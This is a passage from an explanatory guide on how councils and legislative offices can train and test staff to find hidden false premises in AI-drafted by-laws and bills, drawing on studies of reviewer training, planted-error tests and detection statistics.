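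Long lists also have drawbacks. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes for missing any fact of at least medium importance, rather than only critical facts, they caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. The cruder method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because no real note contains everything that came up in the conversation. A reviewer would need two hours to check forty premises at three minutes each, and if the first 35 turn out to be harmless, she may not read the last five carefully. She should cut the list with the negation test before she starts checking, and keep only premises that the argument depends on and that are open to doubt.

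### Software that stops when it can't place a change

Some checks don't need a language model's judgement. The House's Comparative Print Suite turns each amendment in a bill into a command and tries to carry it out on a stored copy of the law. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, who helped build the system, describe it in *Executing United States Bills into Law* (2023). If a bill strikes the word "or" at the end of subparagraph (C), the program looks for "or" in exactly that place. If the word isn't there, the amendment fails and the program notifies the user. The program also flags a bill that strikes "President" from a passage that uses the word several times, unless the bill adds "each place it appears".

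Engadget, citing Politico, contrasts this with general AI tools and reports that the error keeps hallucinations out of draft bills. That claim is too strong, because an invented definition would pass as easily as the one that leaves out Washington DC.

The program can report an error even when the bill is correct. Of 194,151 amendments from the 2021–22 Congress, it parsed 94.5% but completed only 69.15%. In 12.35% of cases it couldn't find the cited law, mostly because its database was incomplete. In another 11.28%, the law did not contain the text that the amendment referred to, because of either a drafting error or faulty data. The program has since changed, so these figures may be out of date.

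Still, a failed command shows the drafter which presupposition to check, and the program doesn't fill the gap with a plausible guess. The Office of the Clerk (2026), which leads the project with the Office of the Legislative Counsel and contractors, reports that more than 400 House staff can use the version that shows how a bill would change current law. They must first take an online course. A staffer who drafts with a chatbot could run the bill through this tool before sending it to the Legislative Counsel's lawyers, who would then have more time for questions such as who counts as a State.

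### Dividing the work

The reviewer should write her own list of premises before she sees a model's. Otherwise she may look no further than the model's list, even though the models did worst at listing premises. The council still decides what the by-law is for.

A model can then add to her list in two ways. In one conversation, she gives it the request and the file but not the draft, and asks it to list every fact and instruction the by-law should reflect. In another, she gives it the request and the draft, and asks it to list each choice in the draft that the request didn't require, with an alternative. She merges the results with her own list, removes the trivial items and ranks the rest.

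The model is probably most useful at the next stage, when it checks one premise at a time against a document that she supplies. She might ask:

> Does the attached licensing act let the council set penalties through by-laws? Answer yes, no or unclear, and quote the section you rely on.

Whether the answer is yes or no, she should confirm that the quotation is real, read the section around it and check the act's definitions. For amendments, cross-references and defined terms, she can use ordinary software or a word search instead of the model, because they are more reliable.

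She still needs to ask people about premises that concern readers or staff time. She shouldn't shorten her own review because a model found nothing, since even the better of the two medical methods failed to flag 63% of the notes that had an omission.

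## Teaching people to find hidden premises

Even the better second models miss most omissions, so a council still depends on how well its own staff can find hidden premises. Training probably improves this skill somewhat, but few studies have measured the effect directly. The best evidence comes from studies of philosophy students and reviewers of medical papers.

### What a reviewer has to learn

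To find the hidden premises in the licensing advice, a reviewer has to know the field, reconstruct the argument and notice presuppositions such as the one in the word "existing". She also has to be willing to stop and examine a sentence even when it reads well.

Of the skills a reviewer needs, knowledge of the field transfers least from one subject to another. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chat assistants 60 problems in Indian contract law. The assistants got 80% to 100% right on offer and acceptance, where the law is settled. They got only 50% to 70% right on problems about when courts should order someone to carry out a contract, though there were just ten of these, too few for precise figures. A 2018 amendment had changed that area of law, and the assistants sometimes applied the old rules. Those answers depended on the premise that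 the old rules were still in force, which a reviewer trained only in logic would have no reason to doubt.

The other abilities should transfer better. The word "existing" presupposes the same thing in a by-law as in a hospital protocol, so a reviewer can use her list of search terms in a new job, though she will need local knowledge to tell whether the presupposition is true. Some evidence, described below, suggests that practice in reconstructing arguments and in questioning a model's answers carries over to new material.

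### The assumption-harvesting workshop

The most direct attempt to teach this skill is a pilot workshop that Frank Cheng describes in *Assumption Harvesting* (2026). Eight people took part in Taipei, in two groups of four. They were final-year undergraduates, master's students and people early in their careers, from fields including accounting and computer science. Each group had two sessions of three and a half hours.

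Cheng first explained how a model generates text and why fluent answers can mislead. Words such as "reasonable" and "best practice", for example, hide a judgement about what counts as good enough. He then taught a routine with four steps:

1. Ask the model what assumptions its answer relies on.
2. Decide which of them don't fit your situation.
3. Ask the model to explain any that you don't understand.
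4. Answer the questions that matter most to you, and correct the assumptions that don't fit.

Participants applied this to a topic of their own. They also practised having a model argue against its own answer and returning to the point in a conversation where a wrong assumption first appeared.

In interviews before the workshop, each participant chose a topic, and a model wrote a short project proposal about it. Participants gave their first reaction, then saw a list of the model's assumptions. They could often tell which ones were fragile or would change the recommendation, such as those about budget or audience. But none of them had described systematically looking for such assumptions in their own use of AI. Cheng concludes that people judge assumptions well once they can see them, but need more help finding them.

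This is plausible, but the exercise didn't test it. It asked participants for a first reaction, and some might have produced a decent list of the proposal's assumptions if asked for one. The four-step routine also gives the model the harder job of listing assumptions, although models are better at judging items than at listing them. Someone who always starts with "What assumptions does this answer rely on?" will practice judging the assumptions the model lists, which she could already do.

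Afterwards, several participants said they had become more sceptical of fluent text. Cheng rightly doesn't claim that this shows an effect. Nobody measured whether participants found more assumptions than before, and there was no comparison group. The reflections were voluntary, the participants were partly self-selected, and Cheng taught the workshop himself. The interview had already introduced them to the idea.

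Testing people before and after the workshop would have helped only a little with so few participants. If the workshop had no effect and each person was equally likely to score higher or lower the second time, six or more of the eight would still improve about 14% of the time. The pilot shows that people from different fields can follow the material, which is a good reason to run a larger trial.

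### Courses that use AI drafts

Law teachers have begun to set similar exercises. In Alsbrook and Chase's *Three Blind Drafts* (2025), students write a research memo and then criticise three sample memos on the same problem. Their teachers tell them that nobody at the law school wrote the samples, but don't reveal that three AI systems did. This is good preparation for jobs like those in the House's legislative office, where lawyers often don't know whether a model wrote a bill they receive.

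TaxProf Blog's *A Next Gen Bar-Style Activity to Prepare Students for AI-Enhanced Law Practice* (2026) describes a plan to give students flawed answers in autumn 2026 and tell them how many errors to find. This makes a good first exercise, but it is easier than real review because students know that something is wrong and when to stop looking.

Other courses cover AI more broadly. Munir's *Integrating Generative AI in Legal Pedagogy* describes "AI for Lawyers", a one-credit course that the University of Kansas offered in summer 2025. *Teaching Contracts* (2026) sets out a contracts course in which students use an AI drafting tool, first to review simple contracts and later to negotiate and draft. For practising lawyers, the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI has made a game in which the player sees a draft motion, has AI "fix" it, and then clicks on the changes that AI shouldn't have made. Because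 players have already seen the original, they practise comparing a text with its source rather than finding a premise missing from both versions.

These exercises seem sensible, but there is little data on whether they work. The teacher on TaxProf Blog plans to ask students whether the exercises help. A briefing from Northeastern University, *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*, recommends having students critique AI-written work but gives no results for such assignments.

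John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students, and 71.1% said they had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. John and colleagues suggest that students start to verify after a bad experience, but it could also be that students who check more citations discover more fabricated ones. If the first explanation is right, teachers could help by having students encounter fabricated citations in class, where they do no harm.

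### A controlled trial with teenagers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured result, from a French middle school. Pupils attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

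The final sample had 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not, all roughly 13 to 15 years old. Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. When trained pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. The workshop had used other subjects, so the habit of questioning seems to have transferred to new material, at least for two days.

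It is less clear that the pupils became more discerning about prompts. Training raised the share of incomplete prompts they rejected from 33.3% to 48.5%. But trained pupils also rejected slightly more of the good prompts (25.6%, up from 20.8%), and the analysis couldn't rule out that the workshop had simply made them more suspicious of every prompt. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers are more encouraging, because the gap in accuracy between good and incomplete prompts was larger in the trained group.

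Timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The study is still better evidence than the Taipei reflections, because the researchers recorded what pupils did. Pupils' own ratings of their thinking habits and views on AI did not reliably predict their behaviour or their scores, which is another reason not to judge a workshop by what participants say about it.

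An alternative is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigates why this has had limited benefits so far. If a model's errors fall into many small groups, people can't remember them all. The usual measure may also hide what people learn, because someone can rightly distrust an answer without being able to produce a better one. The paper still describes the approach as promising. In a council, it is worth teaching staff that the model may assume American law, because the pattern is simple and applies to many requests.

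### Critical thinking and argument mapping

Researchers have studied the teaching of critical thinking for much longer. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 results from experiments that used standardised tests. On average, taught students scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (g = 0.30). If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student would do better than about 62% of the comparison group.

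Results varied a lot between studies. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped. Both general courses and those tied to a subject could work, which supports the idea that some of the skill is general. However, a standardised test of critical thinking doesn't measure whether someone would notice that a council has no power to fine.

Weak study designs also tend to make teaching look more effective. In Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a Technical University of Munich summary of the meta-analysis, studies that only compared students before and after a course had an average effect of 0.39, while experiments with random assignment averaged 0.30. One reason may be that students improve even without the course. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that students make substantial gains during a normal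 college education, but that extra efforts across the curriculum don't necessarily increase those gains in the long term.

Argument mapping is closer to what a reviewer does. A student breaks a text into claims and draws how they support each other. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a version in which a dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text doesn't state. At Princeton, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They began by filling in a few blanks in maps, and after four weeks they drew their own. Instructors gave each student written comments every week. Common mistakes included leaving out important assumptions and adding unnecessary ones, and reviewers can make the same mistakes when they list premises.

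Students took a logical reasoning test from the US law school admission exam at the start and end of term. The seminar group gained 2.6 questions on average, and a comparison group of 56 students gained 0.5. The effect was 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The test used unfamiliar texts, so this is good evidence that skill in reconstructing arguments can transfer beyond the material people practise on.

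A similar course elsewhere may help less. Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, and the seminar group started with lower scores. After adjusting for that difference, the seminar's estimated benefit was about 1.5 test questions. Earlier studies of argument mapping found only slight gains on the same kind of test. The comparison students also didn't receive intensive argument training without maps, so the benefit may have come from the practice and feedback rather than the diagrams.

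The training also takes more time than most offices could spare. The Princeton students practised for at least ten hours a week, or roughly 120 hours in total. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, adds that the method needs skilled instructors, who are scarce. A council could borrow the blanks and the dashed borders for its premise lists without reproducing the seminar.

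### Training reviewers to find planted errors

The closest large test of review training comes from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers at random to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and asked all of them to review the first paper before any training began. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that. The table shows how many of the nine major errors reviewers found on average:

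| Paper | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.13 (24%) | 3.14 (35%) | 2.96 (33%) |
| Third | 2.71 (30%) | 3.37 (37%) | 3.18 (35%) |

Training helped reviewers find about one extra error on the second paper, but they still missed around two-thirds of the errors. On the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' scores on the first paper. The gap narrowed because the untrained group found more errors than before, while the trained groups' averages didn't fall, so the result doesn't show that people forgot what they had learned. The papers may also have differed in difficulty.

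About four in five reviewers predicted that the training would improve their reviews, but Schroter and colleagues concluded that such short training has only a slight effect and did not recommend it.

Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. But every test paper was badly flawed, so a reviewer who had learned only to reject more often would have looked like a better judge. The trial measured how often reviewers caught errors, but not how often they raised false alarms about sound papers. An office that copied this design could end up with staff who object to sound by-laws as well as flawed ones.

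In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a well-known fault in trials, and were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. The parallel isn't exact, but an invented citation is also a well-known fault, and the council's lack of power to fine is a matter of context. Training may therefore help least with the problems that matter most here.

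The wider evidence on training reviewers is no more encouraging. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the BMJ trial with three others, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the results varied considerably. One comparison tested mentoring by a senior reviewer. In two others, the "feedback" was a copy of the editor's rating, which gives a reviewer little idea of what she missed. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests that repeated sessions or a longer course might have more lasting effects than a single session.

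### A course this evidence supports

A council could reasonably try six two-hour sessions spread over three months. The content would follow from the studies above, but nobody has tested this combination:

| Element | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then exercises with less help | Part of the seminar by Cullen and colleagues | Tested only as part of a whole course |
| Drafts with known flaws | Schroter and colleagues used them to measure reviewers, not to teach them | Judgement |
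| Sound drafts mixed in | The BMJ trial had none, so it couldn't detect excessive suspicion | Judgement |
| Feedback on each miss and false alarm | Princeton instructors commented on missing and unnecessary premises | Tested only as part of a whole course |
| Practice in the learner's own field | Realistic problems helped in the review by Abrami and colleagues | Tested for critical thinking, not for reviewing drafts |
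| Sessions spread over months | The benefit of one-off training was small and may not have lasted | Judgement |

The first session could use a clause such as "A host with two upheld complaints shall lose her registration." The instructor shows two hidden premises in dashed boxes. The first is that someone is responsible for deciding whether a complaint is upheld, and the second is that the licensing act lets the council remove a host from the register. The instructor then presents another clause with one box left empty for learners to fill in. By the third session, learners get a two-page draft with the request and the supporting file, and write the whole list of premises themselves.

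Learners should list the hidden premises themselves before they see any list from a model, as they would in a real review. They can then compare the two lists and look up the items where the lists differ.

A good way to include sound drafts is to use the same draft with two different files. In one file, the licensing act lets the council remove hosts from the register, while in the other only a court can. The clause is sound with the first file and flawed with the second, so learners can't succeed by memorising suspicious phrases or objecting to everything. Li and colleagues gave models paired scenarios that work the same way.

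Feedback needs to be specific. Suppose a draft has four flaws, and a learner flags five passages but finds only two of the flaws. A score of "two out of four" would help her about as much as an editor's rating. The instructor should show her the page of the file that would have exposed each flaw she missed, and the source that settles each of her three false alarms. If she missed both flaws because she never opened the act, that is easier to correct than a general lack of care.

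Trainers need to set aside time for field knowledge. Licensing staff could spend part of each session on recent changes to the act and on powers that councils often wrongly think they have. Staff from several departments can share the sessions on arguments and wording.

The earlier calculation of expected cost can roughly show whether the course is worthwhile. Twelve hours of a learner's time at $100 an hour costs $1,200, not counting the instructor. The BMJ training raised the share of errors that reviewers found by about 11 percentage points. If the course did the same for false premises about legal powers, it would save about $270 per draft under the earlier invented figures and recover the cost of the learner's time by her fifth draft. The 2008 analysis gives some reason to fear that the course would help only with the easy errors, in which case it might never recover that cost.

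### The loss of drafting practice

Some lawyers and teachers object that people who no longer draft will lose the knowledge they need to review drafts. Writing a penalty clause, for example, forces someone to look up who can impose the penalty, a step a reader can skip. Congressional staff who bring finished AI text to the legislative lawyers reportedly already know less about their issues. If the objection is right, a course in review might make things worse by making an office more comfortable giving up drafting.

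One response is to control when learners may use AI. Northeastern University describes "reverse scaffolding", a rule from Deakin University in Australia that lets students use AI only for tasks they have first shown they can do alone. In the creative media course described in *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), students similarly did tasks without AI and then repeated them with it. That study measured students' confidence in their abilities, so it can't show whether they judged AI work any better. The rule also covers only the first stage of learning, so a lawyer who showed in 2026 that she could draft a by-law may have forgotten much of how to do it by 2031.

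Another reply is that people also learn by reviewing. The teacher on TaxProf Blog has noticed that at least some students can see errors in other people's work that they can't see in their own. A licensing officer also learns from appeals and from hosts who misunderstand the rules, without drafting anything. This is a fair point about people who already know the field, but less convincing for a new graduate who has never had to choose between a fine and a warning letter.

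University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study in which about 100 upper-level law students analysed sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. One group used AI at key stages, and the other did most of the work without it. AI improved efficiency and performance on some tasks, and the school calls the overall results more encouraging than many might expect. But these students had already learned law, and a single series of tasks can't show what happens to people who stop drafting for years.

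The objection is therefore strongest for newcomers, and the easiest precaution is for staff to keep writing some drafts themselves. A new officer could write her first by-law, contract or grant notice without AI, and experienced staff could do the same once or twice a year. Nobody has tested how much practice is enough. An office could learn something by giving both groups the same flawed drafts each year and checking whether the people who draft less begin to miss more of the flaws.

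## Testing whether a reviewer can find them

An office that tests its staff with flawed drafts every year can easily misread each person's score. A reviewer can find every flaw by objecting to every paragraph. Another may do well on the test but miss the same flaws in ordinary work, where they appear far less often. A signature certifying careful review is even weaker evidence than a test score that a reviewer can find these flaws.

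### Planting the premises

The most direct test takes a realistic draft, with its request and supporting file, and plants premises that the file shows to be false. A model should write the draft in reply to a typical request, so that the seeded passages sit among the kind of phrases reviewers normally see. For the holiday-flat by-law, one seed of each kind might be:

| Kind | Passage in the draft | What the file shows |
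|---|---|---|
| Law | "An officer may enter a registered flat after giving 24 hours' notice." | The licensing act requires the occupier's consent or a warrant. |
| Audience | "The council shall notify hosts of changes by email." | 140 of the 600 hosts registered on paper and gave no email address. |
| Constraints | "An inspector shall visit each flat within 30 days of registration." | The only inspector can make 15 visits a week. |

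None of these passages contains a clue like the word "existing". Other seeds should have one, so that the test also covers premises that a word search can find.

About half of the passages should be sound, so that the score also shows which reviewers object to everything, as the scores in the BMJ trial did not. The method suggested for training, pairing one draft with two different files, also works here if each reviewer sees only one version.

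It is hard to plant errors that test a reviewer well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review tools. His first set was so easy that ordinary models caught nearly all of them. To make the test harder, he had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

Deletions often fail, though. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a consultation note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. By-laws also repeat information, so someone who deletes subletting tenants from the definition of "host" should search the other clauses for them.

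Clumsy wording can also give a seed away. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model insert contradictions into AI conference papers. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit the sentences around them. A colleague who doesn't know where the seeds are should therefore read the draft first and mark anything that sounds odd. Teo and colleagues also found that review systems caught fewer of the contradictions that were further from a paper's main claim, so a test should have seeds in minor clauses as well as in the main duty.

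The sound passages need checking as well. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes, of a kind researchers use as model answers, with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. A by-law from the council's archive may similarly contain false premises that nobody noticed.

### Agreeing the answer key

Before anyone takes the test, two or three experts should work independently through each draft and its file. They should keep a seed only if the passage needs the premise and the file contradicts it or leaves it in serious doubt. They should also look for flaws that nobody planted. If they still disagree about a passage after discussing it, they should drop it.

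Reviewers will raise some premises that aren't in the answer key. The systems in Litvak's test made between 125 and 704 comments each, and he scored only whether these matched the planted errors. The more successful systems tended to comment more, but nobody knows how many of their other comments were right, so it would be unfair to count them all as false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked by hand all 316 mistakes an AI tool had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%).

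Two experts should check each flagged premise that isn't in the answer key against the draft and the file, without knowing who flagged it. If it is a real flaw, they add it to the key and rescore everyone. If the draft doesn't need the premise, or the file confirms it, the flag counts as a false alarm. If the experts can't settle it, the flag should not affect anyone's score.

Rescoring makes the group look slightly better than it is, because at least one reviewer found each added premise, whereas a seed can be missed by everyone. The office should report the score on the original seeds separately.

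Reviewers write their answers in their own words, so a marker also has to decide which answers match the key. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used language models as markers and checked them by mixing six sham defects per document with the real defects they had to look for. A marker who often credits reviewers with finding a sham defect is too generous.

### Grading severity

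Missing the limit on entering people's homes is worse than missing a wrong date for the annual report, so the key should grade each premise. Such grades are only useful if different people would give roughly the same ones. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each grade. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

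The figures in *To Err Is Human* make a good example. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the AI tool called 76 substantive and the human reviewers 86, with 62 on both lists. That leaves 163 on neither list, so the two agreed on 225 mistakes, or 85.6%. Chance alone would produce agreement on 57.3%:

(76/263 × 86/263) + (187/263 × 177/263) = 0.573.

Kappa is therefore (0.856 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573), or about 0.66. The raw agreement of 86% overstates how well the two sides agreed, because both considered most of the mistakes minor and would often have agreed by chance.

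Fox and colleagues found that two models agreed poorly when they graded the importance of the same medical details without written criteria, with a kappa of only 0.177. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.662. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the first two graders were successive models from one family and graded 171 details, while the other two were models from different families and graded 683. Still, an independent clinician who later applied the rubric matched 9 of 12 existing grades exactly and came within one grade on the rest.

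A rubric for the by-law could be short:

| Grade | If the premise is false |
|---|---|
| Critical | The provision has no legal effect, or the advice should be the opposite. |
| Serious | The provision works, but it fails some of the people it covers. |
| Minor | Somebody has to correct a detail that affects no one's rights or money. |

On this rubric, the premise about entering flats is critical and the one about email is serious. Agreement between graders doesn't show that their grades are right, because they can both be too harsh. The rubric that Fox and colleagues used made models grade more severely.

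### Scoring hits and false alarms

Suppose two reviewers take a test with ten flawed and ten sound passages:

| | Flawed passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.84 |
| Reviewer B | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.53 |

A has the higher hit rate, 80% against B's 60%, but she also flags half of the sound passages. *From Process to Evidence* recommends measuring appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. These rates are 50% and 80% for A, and 90% and 60% for B.

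The last column combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime. It assumes that every passage causes the reviewer some degree of doubt, and that she flags the passage if her doubt passes a certain level. Flawed passages cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

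d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For A this gives 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. For B it gives 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Someone who flags passages by tossing a coin would score about 0. When a reviewer flags all or none of the passages in a group, z is infinite, so testers often add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total.

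B is therefore better at telling flawed passages from sound ones, although she finds fewer flaws. She may only need to lower her threshold for flagging. Under the same model, if she lowered it until she also caught 80% of the flaws, she would flag about 24% of the sound passages, half as many as A.

Until B changes her threshold, an office might still prefer A. If five of 100 passages are flawed, A would catch about four and wrongly flag 47 or 48 sound ones, while B would catch about three and wrongly flag nine or ten. If each false alarm costs $25 in staff time, A's extra catch costs about $950, which is worth paying if the flaw would have cost $50,000. But colleagues who receive 48 mistaken queries may stop reading them.

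Ten passages of each kind are also too few to rank the two reviewers. The 95% interval for the true hit rate is roughly 49% to 94% for 8 out of 10, and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. The two d-prime scores differ by 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the difference could easily be luck. Distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take about 65 passages of each kind. Few offices can ask one person to read that many in a day, but they can add up the results of several short tests.

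### Estimating what two reviewers missed

In a seeded draft, the tester knows how many flaws there should be. In a real draft nobody knows, but two reviewers who make separate lists can estimate the number. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who suggested it for printing errors in 1975. If one reader finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors are on both lists, the estimated total is

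e ≈ ab/c.

Suppose one reviewer lists 12 hidden premises, a second lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's premises (6 of 12). If she found half of all the premises there are, and she found 10, there must be about 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves about 4 that neither has found.

The estimate depends heavily on how many premises both reviewers found. If they had 8 in common, the estimate would be 15 premises in total, with 1 still to find. If they had 4 in common, it would be 30 in total, with 12 still to find. The reviewers therefore have to remove false alarms from their lists first, and decide carefully whether "the council can fine hosts" and "the act allows penalties" are the same premise.

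The method also requires the two readers to be independent, but in practice they share blind spots. Suppose the draft has five more premises that only someone who knows a recent housing act would think of, and neither reviewer knows the act. The true total is then 25, but the estimate is still 20, because those five never appear on either list. Similarly, the systems in Litvak's results together caught 93 of his 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

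Even without a complete blind spot, the estimate is too low when some premises are easier to find than others. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of ten obvious premises and a 20% chance of finding each of ten obscure ones, each will list 11 premises on average, with 8.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 14. The reviewers, having found 13 or 14 between them, would conclude that they were nearly finished, but six or seven premises would remain.

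The estimate can also be too high, for example when a lawyer and a housing officer each look only at their own subject and so find few of the same premises.

Software engineers have used estimates of this kind since 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again (*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) also gives four as the minimum. Two reviewers are therefore likely to get an estimate that is too low. If it still shows many premises remaining, they have good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop.

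### Multiple-choice tests

An office could buy a test instead of building one. The Watson-Glaser is a critical thinking test that employers, including law firms and government agencies, use for hiring and promotion. Twelve of its 40 questions are about recognising assumptions (Watson and Glaser, 2018, *Watson-Glaser III Critical Thinking Appraisal User's Guide and Technical Manual*). Each of the 12 gives a statement and a proposed assumption, and the test-taker answers "assumption made" or "assumption not made". For example, someone who plans to save time by flying assumes that it is possible to go by plane.

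Because each question has only two options, someone who guessed all 12 answers would have about a 19% chance of getting eight or more right. The manual also gives the scale's reliability, which measures how consistent its questions are with each other and has a maximum of 1. In the previous edition, which also had 12 such questions, reliability was 0.80 in a large American sample but 0.66 in a smaller British one. The manual advises against using scores with a reliability below 0.70 to hire or promote people.

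Possin (2014), in *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, argues that the test's instructions don't make clear whether an assumption has to be necessary or only probable. In one older question, a traveller to South America decides to get vaccinated first because he wants to be sure of avoiding typhoid. According to the answer key, he assumes that typhoid is more common there than at home. He probably does, but his plan doesn't need it, since he might only want to avoid falling ill on an expensive trip. In Ennis's terms, test-takers get credit for identifying a used assumption in a section that is supposed to test for needed ones. Possin concludes that people who know more logic could score lower. The publisher has since dropped that question from at least one newer form, but an office that writes its own test could easily repeat the mistake.

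Some questions on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, require test-takers to choose which of five statements an argument depends on. These questions are closer to the negation test, and a guess is right only one time in five. For example, the argument might be that the town can identify every holiday flat because it has a register of landlords. The right answer would be "Everyone who lets a holiday flat is on the register of landlords." Given that sentence, a careful reader can suppose it false and see that the argument fails.

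A reviewer of a real draft has to think of the missing premise herself. Multiple choice can't measure whether she would, because it gives her the premise and asks only for a judgement. The language models judged single words well but listed them badly, so doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at the other, though people may not have the same gap. Multiple choice also can't measure whether she would stop to question a paragraph that reads smoothly, or open the licensing act to check it.

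### What the scores predict

Watson and Glaser report that people with higher scores tend to do better at work and in training. Among 250 applicants to a global law firm, scores correlated at 0.44 with later performance ratings, collected four times over two years. The scores therefore account for about 19% of the variation in those ratings. The correlation was 0.62 with final grades for 123 students on a legal training course, and 0.39 with supervisors' ratings of overall performance for 64 government analysts.

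These are respectable figures for a hiring test, but they come from the publisher's manual and concern the whole test, not the 12 questions on assumptions. Possin points out that they could reflect a general ability to do well in tests. The manual gives this some support, since scores correlated at 0.52 with IQ among 62 university students. A supervisor's rating is also a weak measure of skill at finding hidden premises, because a supervisor who misses a premise can't mark anyone down for missing it too.

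The evidence for the LSAT is less direct, because none of it is about reviewing drafts. *Summary of 2021–2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results*, from LSAC, the organisation that runs the test, evaluates how well scores predict first-year law school grades. *The LSAT and Its Lack of Relevance to Lawyering*, a column from the Association of Legal Administrators, cites internal company data on lawyers at top firms, in which the LSAT's link with performance averaged only 0.9%. Nobody outside the company can check that figure. It may also understate the connection, because top firms mostly hire people with high scores, which leaves little variation in scores to compare.

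### Rare flaws

Half of the passages in the test are flawed, but the share in real drafts is probably much lower, and people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. According to *The message matters*, researchers have replicated the effect many times.

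Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested it on professionals at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a test session, where half of the cases were cancers:

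| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 30% | 20% |
| Test session | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in normal work. In the test session, all six readers found seven of these. The difference in the number of healthy cases flagged was small enough to be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues think that people become more reluctant to flag anything when targets are rare. That change of threshold would raise misses and lower false alarms, but it may not be the whole explanation. The radiologists also seem to have been worse at telling the cases apart in normal work, where these rates give a d-prime of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the test session. This comparison is rough because it combines the results of different readers.

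In the test session, the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. Whatever the cause, a council reviewer who catches 88% of flaws in a test could catch far fewer at her desk.

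Reading a by-law is very different from searching an image, but the effect is probably not limited to images. In the trivia experiments described earlier, people also caught more false premises when such premises were common.

### Testing during ordinary work

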